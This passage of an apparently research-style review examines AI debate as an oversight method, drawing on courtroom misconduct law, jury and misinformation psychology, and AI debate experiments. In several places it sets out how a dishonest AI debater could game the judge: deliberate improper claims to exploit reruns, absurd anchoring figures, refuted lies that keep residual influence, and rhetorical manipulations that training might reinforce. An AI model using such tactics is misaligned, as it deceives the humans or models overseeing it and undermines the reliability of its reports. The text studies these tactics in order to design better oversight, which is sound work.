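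Justice Rehnquist held that it could, unless the prosecutor had intended to provoke the request for a mistrial. The lower courts had found no such intent. He rejected a broader test of "overreaching" by prosecutors because it offered virtually no standards and might not help defendants as a group, since trial judges could become reluctant to grant a mistrial that might free the defendant for good. But intent is difficult to prove. *When Double Jeopardy Should Bar Retrial in Cases of Prosecutorial Misconduct*, in the *Columbia Law Review*, discusses a Nevada case in which the state's highest court accepted a trial judge's finding that the prosecutor had not acted in bad faith, and so allowed a second trial.

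The remaining remedy is to punish the lawyer personally. A lawyer who defies a trial judge's order can be held in contempt of court, which can mean a fine or jail. Rulings before trial help here too, because asking a doubtful question becomes plain disobedience once the judge has forbidden it. State authorities can also discipline lawyers, in serious cases by suspending them or taking away their licences. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.4(e), on which many states base their own rules, forbids trial lawyers to allude to matters that they don't reasonably believe are relevant or that admissible evidence won't support. It also bars them from asserting personal knowledge of disputed facts, except as witnesses, and from giving a personal opinion on guilt or on a witness's credibility. The prosecutor's opening remark about the mayor in Georgia would have broken this rule.

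Unlike reversal, punishment of this kind can be imposed without showing that the remark changed the verdict. It is also the main threat against a defence lawyer whose improper remark wins an acquittal, since the prosecution cannot appeal. In Miller's case, the Supreme Court called the question an attempt to violate the rule in *Doyle* but ordered no punishment for the prosecutor.

### How far the comparison with AI debate holds

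A trial and an AI debate both rely on partisan advocates to inform a fallible decision-maker who usually can't investigate independently. But the remedies that are most burdensome for courts are often the easiest to apply in AI debate.

If a debater makes an improper claim in an AI debate, the designers can discard the debate and run it again, which takes some computing time. An AI judge can start again with no memory of what it read. Human judges are harder to replace, but finding another reader is still much easier than seating another jury. Researchers can also repeat the debate without the claim, which no court could do for Miller. If they can measure how far judges obey instructions, they don't have to presume that judges do.

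However, easy reruns bring back the problem in *Oregon v. Kennedy*. Suppose a dishonest debater wins a third of its debates, and the designers allow one rerun whenever a debater says something improper. If the dishonest debater can tell when it is losing, it can say something improper in every first debate it would otherwise lose. It then wins a third of the first debates and a third of the reruns, for a total of about 56%. A rerun on its own may therefore reward the misconduct. Courts address this by asking what the advocate intended, but that looks unpromising here because training rewards whatever wins, regardless of intent.

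Designers can also edit a transcript before the judge sees it. A court can do this with a written confession but not with a question that a prosecutor has just asked aloud. *Gray* and *Samia* suggest that the appearance of the edit matters, since a visible gap invites the reader to guess what was there. Deciding what to remove is harder. Trial judges can recognise much improper material by its type. They can see that a question concerned Miller's silence without knowing whether he was guilty, and that a prosecutor was giving a personal opinion without knowing whether the mayor took kickbacks. A false technical claim in an AI debate can't be recognised this way, and if supervisors could reliably recognise it by other means, they might not need the debate. Evidence rules are therefore a better model for removing unsupported accusations and emotional appeals than for removing plausible errors.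 Proposals to have a mediator screen debaters' arguments have the same limitation.

AI debaters have no licence or career to lose, but designers can deter them more directly by penalising every improper claim they detect during training. Designers can also make a debater forfeit the debate for such a claim. Courts are reluctant to impose the equivalent on a prosecutor because it could free a guilty defendant, whereas a forfeited debate may lead to only one wrong verdict among thousands. However, under *Berger*, prosecutors are servants of the law who must seek justice and not merely try to win. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no such duty. If some prosecutors argue improperly despite their duty, debaters trained only to win have even less reason to avoid doing so.

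Small effects also matter more in training than in court. Courts set aside the legal presumption only when a remark's effect is close to devastating, which is tolerable if most improper remarks are accidents and each trial is separate. But a training process that compares thousands of debates could reinforce a tactic whose advantage is far too small to make an appeals court overturn a verdict.

Disregarding a refuted claim may be easier for a judge in AI debate than disregarding inadmissible evidence is for jurors, who often have to ignore something that is probably true. A coerced confession, for example, is inadmissible even if it is accurate. In his dissent from Brennan, Justice Byron White argued that jurors would struggle to understand and follow such a rule, but could readily disregard a statement once they understood why it was unreliable. He wrote that people do this all the time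 and that responsible judgement would be impossible otherwise. A debate judge who has just accepted a refutation already understands why the claim is unreliable. If White was right, the claim would keep less influence than the courts' worst experiences with jury instructions suggest. However, the majority rejected his conclusion about confessions like Evans's, and neither side had any measurements.

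A more general objection to borrowing from evidence law is that the law serves aims besides truth. Privileges protect what people tell their lawyers or spouses even when it would settle the case. The rule in *Doyle* exists mainly to keep an implied promise to suspects, although the Supreme Court also thought that silence after a warning is weak evidence of guilt. Rules that developed to meet the needs of a legal system may not be the ones that best help a judge find the right answer.

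Defenders of the comparison can reply that the Federal Rules of Evidence list "ascertaining the truth" as a goal and mostly serve it. The rules admit anything that makes a relevant fact even slightly more or less probable, and most of the exceptions cover evidence that people tend to misjudge. Courts interpret privileges narrowly because privileges obstruct the search for truth. The law mostly pursues other aims outside the rules of evidence, such as through time limits on lawsuits or the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

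This reply is fairly convincing about which evidence to exclude, but much less so about what to do once a jury has heard it. Those rules rest largely on cost and finality, as the court acknowledged in *Richardson*. Rules that aim at truth can also fail, because courts seldom learn whether a verdict was correct and so get little feedback on their rules. Evidence law is probably most useful to designers of AI debate as a list of arguments that experienced people expect to mislead. Measuring how much influence such arguments keep after a correction requires comparing people who heard them with people who did not.

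## Whether people discount a claim they are told to disregard

Measuring how much of a claim's influence remains after people are given grounds to disregard it requires three groups. One group never hears the claim, another hears it and is free to use it, and a third hears it along with an instruction or a reason to disregard it. Many experiments leave out one of these groups, so they can show that some influence remains but not what share of the original influence that is.

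Psychologists have tested whether mock jurors, sitting trial judges and readers of corrected news reports discount claims they are told to disregard. The results vary widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on the reason people are given for disregarding the claim.

### Mock jurors

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an experiment that Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers published in 1997. College students read a summary of a weak case against a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour, and 24% of them convicted him. Other students also learned of a wiretapped phone call in which he incriminated himself. When the judge admitted the call, 79% convicted. When the judge told jurors to disregard it because the police had recorded it without a warrant, 55% convicted. The admitted call had raised the conviction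 rate by 55 percentage points, and 31 of those points, or 56% of the increase, remained after the instruction to disregard it. When the judge excluded the call because the recording was inaudible, 24% convicted, the same rate as among students who never learned of it.

The students could ignore the call when they had reason to think it worthless, but they only partly ignored it when it was good evidence but the police should not have had it.

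Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants in total. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes their description of the remaining effect as small but robust. The effect is stronger when the evidence is inadmissible because someone obtained it illegally. It is also stronger when the trial judge gives no reason for the instruction, so giving one may help.

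Giving people a reason to disregard evidence doesn't always help. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, mock jurors who heard a legal explanation for why evidence was excluded did worse at disregarding it than those who heard no explanation. This makes sense because a legal explanation doesn't make the evidence seem any less true.

Questioning the motives of whoever introduced the evidence has worked better than telling people to disregard it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes two studies in which a defence lawyer asked why the press had printed incriminating information, or why the prosecutor had brought up inadmissible testimony. Mock jurors then convicted about as often as people who had never heard the information. An honest debater could try asking why its opponent needed a false claim.

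Sandberg and her co-authors tested four measures using a case about a fatal shooting in a bar fight, in which jurors heard about the defendant's old conviction. The measures were having the defence lawyer question the prosecution's motives, having the trial judge explain why the conviction was inadmissible, having jurors promise in advance to disregard such evidence, and having them write advice for future jurors. Among 322 participants, only the combination of all four made a significant difference. In a second experiment, with 624 participants, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times higher with the usual instruction than with all four measures, but this was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

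Jurors in the second experiment convicted at similar rates with and without an instruction to disregard the old conviction, but this doesn't show that such instructions fail. The old conviction made no significant difference even when nobody objected to it, so there was no measurable effect for an instruction to remove. Jurors who received the package also convicted less often than those who never heard about the old conviction, possibly because the package made them more sympathetic to the defence.

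### When the instruction backfires

Some experiments suggest that telling jurors to disregard something makes them use it more. In the 1950s, the University of Chicago's jury project played a recording of a trial about a car accident to 30 mock juries. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they heard that the defendant had no insurance, $37,000 when they heard that he was insured, and $46,000 when they heard that he was insured but the trial judge, after an objection, told them to disregard it. By the usual calculation, residual influence was 325% ($13,000 / $4,000).

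That number is not very reliable, because thirty juries split three ways is a small sample and damages vary widely even when no one has heard improper evidence. In the research by Wistrich and colleagues, two groups of trial judges read almost identical accounts of an injury, with no forbidden figure in either, and awarded averages of about $1.4 million and $808,000.

Instructions could plausibly backfire, though, because people often resist when someone restricts what they may consider, which psychologists call reactance. Sandberg and colleagues note that jurors seem to resist strong warnings most. Other experiments have found that instructions have no effect, work partly or work completely. In a few, jurors overcompensated, favouring the objecting side more than if they had never heard the evidence. Sommers and Kassin found this in 2001 among people who enjoy effortful thinking. A debate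 judge who reacted that way would penalise a debater for lying, so the tactic would fail.

Whether people can disregard a claim also depends on the kind of evidence and the strength of the rest of the case. In the two experiments of *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (2009), mock jurors ignored neutral evidence but not unusual evidence. Other research has found that emotional information is especially hard to set aside. In a 1973 experiment by Stanley Sue and colleagues, an inadmissible recording influenced jurors when the other evidence was weak, whatever the trial judge told them, but had no effect when the other evidence was strong. A dishonest debater would therefore do best with an unusual or emotional claim in a close debate.

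### Forbidden evidence and false claims

Most of these jurors had to ignore something that was probably true, whereas a judge in AI debate has to ignore something that the opponent has shown to be false. Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt compared the two tasks in a 1994 experiment, which Wistrich and his co-authors also describe. Students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. Those who had heard nothing bad about her gave an average rating of 9.33. The average was 6.58 among those who had first heard something negative about her from a person secretly working for the researchers.

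In one version, this person then asked them to forget it, saying "I probably shouldn't have told you those things." The average barely moved, to 6.71, so about 95% of the effect remained. In another version, the person said the story was really about somebody else. The average rose to 8.09, so about 45% of the effect remained.

Correcting the mistake therefore worked far better than asking people to ignore what still seemed true. Justice White predicted something like this in his *Bruton* dissent, arguing that people can readily disregard a statement once they understand why it is unreliable. The result for the inaudible wiretap fully supports his argument, but the result for the teaching assistant supports it only partly, because the students had every reason to discard the story and still marked her down by more than a point.

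Jurors who use forbidden evidence may not be making an error. A juror who wants to reach the right verdict has a good reason to consider a genuine confession, even if the police recorded it illegally. The law asks jurors to ignore it for other reasons, such as discouraging illegal wiretaps, and jurors may care more about convicting a murderer. Their disobedience therefore reflects how much they value the rule as well as how well they can control their thinking. A judge has no such reason to use a refuted claim, so studies of true but forbidden evidence probably overstate how much influence a refuted claim would keep.

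Even a refuted claim can deserve a little weight. If a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the refutation is mistaken, the judge should keep about 10% of the change the claim made to their probability. A student might also reasonably suspect that the story about the teaching assistant was true and that the speaker was now covering it up. A refuted claim's influence is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the listener's remaining doubt about the refutation justifies. However, a lying debater gains the same reward whether that influence comes from reasonable doubt or from bias.

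### Trial judges

Trial judges have legal training and constant practice at setting evidence aside. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 of them at five judicial conferences. Each judge read several short cases and ruled on each one. Some versions of the cases included information the judge was supposed to ignore, and the researchers compared rulings with and without it.

In one case, a consultant claimed that a film studio's owner had offered him a producer's credit. Of 45 trial judges given no further information, 25 (56%) found for him. Other judges also heard a private recording in which he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of the 24 who ruled that the recording was privileged, and so had to disregard it, only 7 (29%) found for him, close to the 3 of 12 (25%) among judges who allowed it.

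The pattern was similar in a sexual assault case. Of the 55 trial judges who did not hear evidence about the complainant's sexual history, 27 (49%) convicted. Of those who heard it, 7 of the 35 who excluded it (20%) and 1 of the 13 who admitted it convicted. These results imply a residual influence of about 86% for the recording and 70% for the sexual history. Both figures are rough, because few trial judges admitted the evidence, and those who did may already have thought it more important.

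Inadmissible information also affected how much money trial judges awarded. In a case about a man who lost an arm, some judges were told what his lawyer had demanded in failed settlement talks and reminded that the demand was not evidence. A demand of $175,000 lowered the average award from about $1.4 million to $612,000. A demand of $10 million raised it from $808,000 to $2.2 million.

This is an example of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have recently seen. Anchoring is worrying for AI debate because it can happen even when nobody believes the number. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature if they had first considered whether it was above 558 degrees Fahrenheit, an obviously impossible figure. A debater arguing about a quantity might therefore gain from proposing an absurd figure, even if the judge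 never took it seriously.

But the trial judges ignored some information completely or almost completely. In a robbery case, police kept questioning a suspect after he asked for a lawyer. He then wrote a confession containing a detail they had not told him, so he was almost certainly guilty. Of the 53 trial judges who excluded the confession, 11 (21%) convicted him, compared with 9 of the 51 (18%) who never saw it. In a case about a car search, 28% of the trial judges who knew the search had turned up drugs and a murder weapon thought the police had sufficient grounds for it, compared with 24% of those who didn't know.

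Wistrich and his co-authors are not sure why. They doubt that trial judges take the constitutional rights involved in both cases more seriously than a client's right to speak privately to a lawyer. They suggest that trial judges may be more careful when an appeals court is likely to review the decision. In search cases, trial judges may also apply a rule of thumb about officers who say they smelled drugs, regardless of what the search found. If so, following a fixed rule could protect a judge better than trying to forget the information.

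Neither result rules out a small effect. The search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 10 points.

### Corrected news reports

Research on corrected misinformation is closer to AI debate, because people are told that a claim is false, not just that they must disregard it. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert ran the standard experiment in 1994. American students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that flammable materials had been carelessly stored in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. A control group read only that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the report about equally well, but the group that had read the false claim referred to it more when explaining the fire.

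Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, report that the groups in the original experiment differed by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. They repeated the experiment in French with 44 participants, who answered each question by dividing ten points among four explanations. They found the effect again, although a sample this small can reliably detect only a large effect.

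In an earlier replication attempt by Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers, the control group never read as fact that the closet held oil paint and gas cylinders. They read a message that the closet was empty, which also mentioned reports of paint and gas inside it. Yet this group mentioned the paint and gas as often as the group that had first read the claim as fact. Connor Desai and Reimers thought that even a denial might have given the control group the idea. Laurent and colleagues reply that people may think of flammable materials without any prompting, and that the correction may have worked.

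The disagreement matters for debate because a refutation has to mention the claim it refutes. If mentioning paint is enough to influence people, the honest debater's reply could add to the claim's residual influence. But an eye-tracking study, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), found that reminding readers of the original claim reduced its influence. On that evidence, an honest debater should state clearly which claim it is refuting.

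According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, a corrected claim can still influence people even when they remember the correction, and even when they have been warned that misinformation tends to persist. Corrections still help considerably. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarises the usual finding that a correction reduces people's reliance on the claim, but often not to the level of people who never encountered it. Meta-analyses by Chan and colleagues and by Walter and Tukachinsky also provide evidence of this continued influence.

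Retracted claims influence people less consistently when the claims are about a person. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which participants read 27 statements about a man called John. The researchers later retracted one statement for some participants, for example that John had an affair with his best friend's wife. They found mixed evidence that the retracted statement continued to count against him. The 45% figure from the teaching assistant experiment may therefore be too high for claims of this kind.

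### Why some of the influence remains

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. Flammable materials explain why the warehouse burned, but once readers learn that the closet was empty, they have no explanation. They may prefer a complete account that is partly false to an accurate one that is incomplete. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, such as arson. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports that such corrections do weaken the effect but often don't eliminate it.

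An honest debater is in a good position to replace a refuted claim with a true explanation because it is defending the correct answer. In a debate about physics, for example, it can point out the mistake in its opponent's account and explain what really makes the water behave as it does. Only denying the lie takes fewer words but may leave the judge more influenced by it.

People also draw conclusions from a claim before they learn that it is false. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them invented scores. Even after learning that all the notes were fake, students with high scores expected to do well at a genuine version of the task, and those with low scores expected to do badly. One student had decided that she was good at the task because she liked the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself, and she still had this explanation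 after her score was discredited.

This could happen in a debate without the judge noticing. Suppose an early false claim makes an honest debater look careless, and the judge reads a later, ambiguous statement as another sign of carelessness. Once the claim is refuted, the judge discards it but may never reconsider the ambiguous statement.

Another possible cause is memory failure. The false claim may come to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. This should be less of a problem in AI debate, where the judge usually has the whole transcript and the refutation may be only a few lines below the claim.

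Hey and colleagues tried to separate faulty memory from incomplete revision of the story as explanations for why retracted claims still influence people. They gave 435 people a news report about a waterworks that had closed after dead fish appeared in the water. The report blamed a company for dumping chemicals and later retracted the accusation. Each statement came from either a journalist or a less credible blogger, and readers learned the source either before or after reading the statement. Participants answered questions about their understanding of the event after the accusation and again after the retraction.

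When readers knew the sources in advance, the accusation lingered more if the accuser was credible and less if the corrector was credible. These effects came largely from how readers understood the event after the retraction. When readers learned about the sources only afterwards, credibility made no difference, although they could still have used it in their final judgements. This supports the explanation that readers don't fully revise their understanding over one based purely on memory failure.

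It is also discouraging for debate, because a judge usually learns that a debater is unreliable only after hearing the lie. The studies in which a lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives are more encouraging. But those lawyers gave jurors an explicit reason to be suspicious, whereas readers of the waterworks report only learned whether a source was a journalist or a blogger.

People have trouble disregarding forbidden evidence in large part because they are reluctant to ignore what seems true. That reluctance should matter little once a judge accepts that a claim is false. Trying to suppress a thought may also cause problems. In the experiment behind Justice Stevens's mention of a white bear, students trying not to think of one thought of it more than once a minute. But a judge can think about a claim without being swayed by it, since a debate judge who keeps remembering the passport objection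 can also remember Bob's answer.

### How much might remain in an AI debate

The table gives the residual influence for the experiments where it can be calculated. The figures for trial judges rely on the small groups who chose to admit the evidence.

| What people heard | Why they should disregard it | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretapped call | The police recorded it illegally | 56% |
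| Wiretapped call | Nobody could tell what was said | 0% |
| Bad story about a teaching assistant | The speaker should not have told it | 95% |
| Bad story about a teaching assistant | It was about someone else | 45% |
| Client's recorded admission (trial judges) | It was privileged | 86% |
| Complainant's sexual history (trial judges) | The law excludes it | 70% |
| Defendant's insurance | The law excludes it | 325% |

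Only the inaudible call and the mistaken story resemble a refuted claim, and they kept 0% and 45% of their original effect. Most studies of corrected news reports find that some effect remains, but they usually compare people who saw the correction only with people who never read the claim. Measuring the share that remains also requires a group who read the claim and never see a correction, which *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* included. A reasonable guess is that a clearly refuted claim keeps between none and half of its original effect. In the earlier model, a lie that kept about 39% of its weight changed the verdict of a judge who always picks the likelier answer. The scales are not identical, but 39% falls within the guessed range, so these experiments cannot settle whether the tactic would work in a typical debate.

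Mock trials are poor imitations of real ones. Participants often read a few pages rather than hear days of testimony, so one forbidden item can dominate the case. Their verdicts also have no real consequences. Wistrich and his co-authors point out that acquitting an imaginary robber is easier than freeing a real one, so trial judges may be less likely to disregard forbidden evidence in court than on a questionnaire. Many mock jurors also decide alone. Some experiments found that discussion helps jurors disregard evidence, but another found the opposite. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* reports that working together reduces the influence of corrected misinformation.

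Several of these weaknesses matter less for AI debate, because a debate judge may well be much like a mock juror: one person reading a short text about strangers, with little personally at stake. The more important difference between debate and these experiments is how people learn that they should disregard the claim. Jurors usually get a brief instruction, and readers of the warehouse story get a single sentence. An honest debater can explain why the claim is false, offer a better explanation and answer the judge's remaining doubts, so refuted claims could influence the judge less than they influenced people in these experiments.

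On the other hand, the researchers wrote one false claim and measured its average effect. They didn't try hundreds of versions to find the one that people had most trouble disregarding.

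## Whether misleading arguments sway the judges of AI debates

Liu and colleagues ran such a search on a small scale, using AI debates instead of trials. They gave one side of a debate a misleading style of argument and tested the debate on six AI models. If at least one model moved towards that side and none moved away, they kept the debate; otherwise, they generated another version. They then showed the debates they had kept to people.

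### Rhetoric in detective stories

The debates concerned four short mysteries with known solutions. The honest debater accused the real culprit, and the dishonest debater accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. The honest debater accused Fiona, a guest whose pointed heels could have left the marks in the bedroom carpet, and the dishonest debater accused a colonel. Each debater recounted the facts, made an accusation and then answered the other.

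The researchers manipulated one debater's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways. The debater kept returning to a fact from its opening (anchoring), committed a fallacy such as a false choice between two options, described ordinary facts in legal or technical jargon, or argued at greater length. Each manipulation was applied to the honest debater in some versions and the dishonest debater in others. Adding one plain version of each story brought the total to 68 debates. Each of 369 participants read one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the side that accused the real culprit.

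On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but each was based on about 75 participants and none was statistically significant on its own. Some of the manipulations therefore worked, but it isn't clear from this study which ones did.

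The 8.6 points are half the gap between two groups. Participants chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a manipulation, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. In the plain debates, they chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, which makes the result harder to interpret. Compared with a plain debate, a manipulation gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker nothing. This pattern may be chance, since only 72 people read a plain debate and their 70.8% could easily be ten points off. The comparison with plain debates is the weakest part of the study, though it is the one that shows whether a manipulation helped.

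Participants were right only about half the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates, roughly what they would have achieved by guessing. The manipulations would probably shift judgments less in a debate with stronger honest evidence. They left overall accuracy unchanged because each side used them about equally often, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any manipulation. Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an advantage of going first, but the honest debater spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% on one of the first two stories and 29% on one of the other two.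 Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story's difficulty.

The order of arguments can also sway AI judges. Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind said in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that models are susceptible to details such as "which debater had the last word". Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously for this reason, and ran each debate again with the arguments swapped.

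After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 88 (30%) correctly named the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. This gap is weak evidence that spotting a trick protects people from it, because the question came after the verdict, and people who have just rejected a debater will more readily call that debater biased. Participants also reported bias in 49% of plain debates, nearly as often as in manipulated ones (55%), so many of the correct answers may have been guesses.

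Even if noticing the manipulation helped people resist it, it didn't help them tell which debater was honest. Participants who identified the manipulative side were right 52% of the time, and the rest 51%. That makes sense, because the honest debater was the manipulative one in half of these debates. Being familiar with the particular bias didn't help either.

### Why this does not test refuted claims

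Liu and colleagues let the debaters interpret the evidence misleadingly but forbade them to invent facts. Because the debaters had no false factual claims to retract, the study tests how presentation affects judges, not how refuted falsehoods do.

The researchers also left the other side's speeches unchanged when they added a manipulation to one side. The opponent's rebuttal answered the substance of the accusation, but it couldn't object to jargon or point out a false choice, because the researchers had planned it without those manipulations. Participants therefore never read a refutation of the manipulation that swayed them. A live opponent might have removed some or all of the effect.

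Not everything in the study is probably bias, either. Length had the largest estimated effect of the four, but the longer arguments also contained a second reason for the accusation, with its own supporting facts. One participant who read such a debate preferred the case against the colonel because his baggy suit had large pockets, which seemed a better opportunity than some dents in a carpet. The pockets were the additional reason in the researchers' plan for that story. This participant reached the wrong answer, but a judge who is swayed by more evidence isn't necessarily making a mistake.

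The preselection is easier to defend. The 8.6-point estimate comes only from manipulated debates that had already swayed an AI model, so ordinary jargon or long-windedness may have less effect. But a debater that learns from its results would also discard rhetoric that failed, so preselected rhetoric is arguably the right thing to test.

### How much a reply removes

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on what a reply does. The researchers recruited 68 people with firm views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. Participants judged factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, before and after either a debate or a consultancy. They could question the AI systems, which argued from reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while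 consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after). For the sceptics alone, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

The mainstream participants who started with the right answer are the most informative group here. The table shows how many of them an AI system persuaded to abandon that answer, calculated from the figures Rahman and colleagues report.

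| What they heard | Share who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| A consultant defending the right answer | 9% |
| A consultant defending the wrong answer | 61% |
| A debate between the two answers | 13% |

An unopposed argument for the wrong answer convinced most of these people. When an opponent could reply, the share who switched was only slightly higher than the 9% among people who had heard only support for the right answer. If we take that 9% as the rate at which people change their minds for other reasons, the argument for the wrong answer had about a tenth as much effect in a debate as it did unopposed.

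That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much influence a claim keeps after it is refuted. Besides refuting claims, the honest debater made its own case, which pulled participants back towards the right answer. A refuted claim could have kept much of its influence and still lost to the stronger case. In a closer debate, that remaining influence might have decided the verdict. The groups are also small, with the two consultancy figures based on 68 and 76 sessions.

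An older experiment suggests that better debaters increase the honest side's advantage. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI models debate questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, and human judges were right 88% and 78% of the time. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and submit the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

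If refuted lies were an easy way to win, optimising the debaters for persuasiveness would probably have produced more of them and helped the dishonest side. However, choosing the best of 16 drafts is only mild optimisation, and the models had already learned from human feedback to be fairly honest. The debaters also had less room to lie than usual, because a tool checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified ones. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

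The tool produced something close to an unretractable claim. An unverified quotation is like testimony struck from the record at a trial, because the debate's judge can still read it but is not supposed to rely on it. Under the early instructions, AI judges believed quotations labelled unverified as much as verified ones. At least some heeded the label only after the researchers made the instructions stricter.

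Khan and colleagues also read every debate in which a human judge had picked the wrong answer. Most often the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations, so refuted claims that still swayed the judge were apparently not the main problem. But they relied on the transcripts and the judges' own explanations, and a judge who has consciously rejected a claim is unlikely to mention that it still affected them.

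### Judges that can check for themselves

An AI judge that can check a claim itself doesn't have to depend on the opponent. In the forum experiment where AI judges could question an oracle, the debates were about three invented worlds. The debaters had a description of the world, but the judge did not. There were three debates on each of 106 questions. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

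| Statements the judge could check | Larger judge (70 billion parameters) | Smaller judge (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

A few checks made both judges worse, but with 20 checks the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. Irrelevant truths usually misled the smaller judge, and wrong answers from the oracle usually misled the larger one. In one case, the larger judge checked whether an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed. The oracle should have replied that the text didn't address the point, but it replied "no", which damaged the honest debater's case.

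That error is a false refutation of a true claim, and the judge took it seriously. A judge that reacts so strongly to refutations may be hard to sway with a refuted lie, but it is vulnerable to an opponent who can get true statements rejected on a technicality.

More surprisingly, the larger judge still picked the right answer 98% of the time without any checks, after hearing both sides argue about worlds it knew nothing about. Something in the debates must have revealed the answer. In the published sample, the dishonest debater concedes the most damaging fact against its position and merely calls it misleading. Both debaters were copies of the larger judge's model and had not been trained to deceive it. The experimenter asks whether a malicious debater could do better than arguing for the wrong answer as convincingly as possible. One candidate strategy is to make false claims, expecting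 them to be refuted.

Elasky and colleagues also measured how often judges did their own checking on the programming and logic problems. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 91% of the debates it decided correctly. In one of the other two pairings, the share was 67% to 82% in consultancies but 16% to 31% in debates.

In the three successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This is consistent with judges checking claims themselves, because such a judge rejects a false claim before anyone refutes it. A judge that treats the speeches as testimony has only one speaker's word against another's. Judges can check code and logic puzzles much more easily than the research questions for which people want debate. Refuted claims are most likely to sway the judge on tasks where it can't check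 them, and Elasky and colleagues leave those tasks to future work.

### AI judges and withdrawn evidence

AI judges might also overreact when a claim is refuted. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten AI models some evidence and a question, then withdrew part of the evidence and asked again. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Every model correctly chose the candidate with priority at first. The researchers then withdrew that candidate's priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched 93.1% of the time. But when the original candidate had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, the models kept that candidate only 46.7% of the time.

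The models seem to have treated losing one reason for a candidate as a reason against that candidate. A debate judge that did this would penalize a debater too heavily for a refuted claim, so the tactic would backfire. It would also penalize an honest debater too heavily for a small mistake the debater had corrected.

The habit wasn't universal. In a task about tracking a changing situation, the models did slightly worse when the answer should have changed than when it should have stayed the same. Brief reasoning before the second answer raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, while instructions to review the remaining evidence added only a few points. The models were also fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they learned of the withdrawal from a user's instruction rather than an opponent's argument.

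Other evidence suggests that the influence lingers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which AI judges saw the scores that earlier judges had given. The judges moved towards those scores, and telling them to disregard the scores did not remove the effect. This resembles the trouble mock jurors have disregarding inadmissible evidence, because an earlier score may well be right and nobody had shown otherwise. The same paper mentions judges that often ignored a wrong reference answer, so AI judges evidently don't follow everything they are shown.

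### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have inserted a false claim into an AI debate, had the opponent refute it, and compared the verdicts with those from the same debate without the claim. The survey of earlier debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, from October 2026, describes none that does this. It would not be hard to do. Researchers would need three versions of each debate:

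- In the plain version, the dishonest debater makes no false claim, and neutral text of the same length fills the space.
- In the unanswered version, the dishonest debater makes the false claim, and neutral text replaces the refutation.
- In the refuted version, the dishonest debater makes the claim and the honest debater refutes it.

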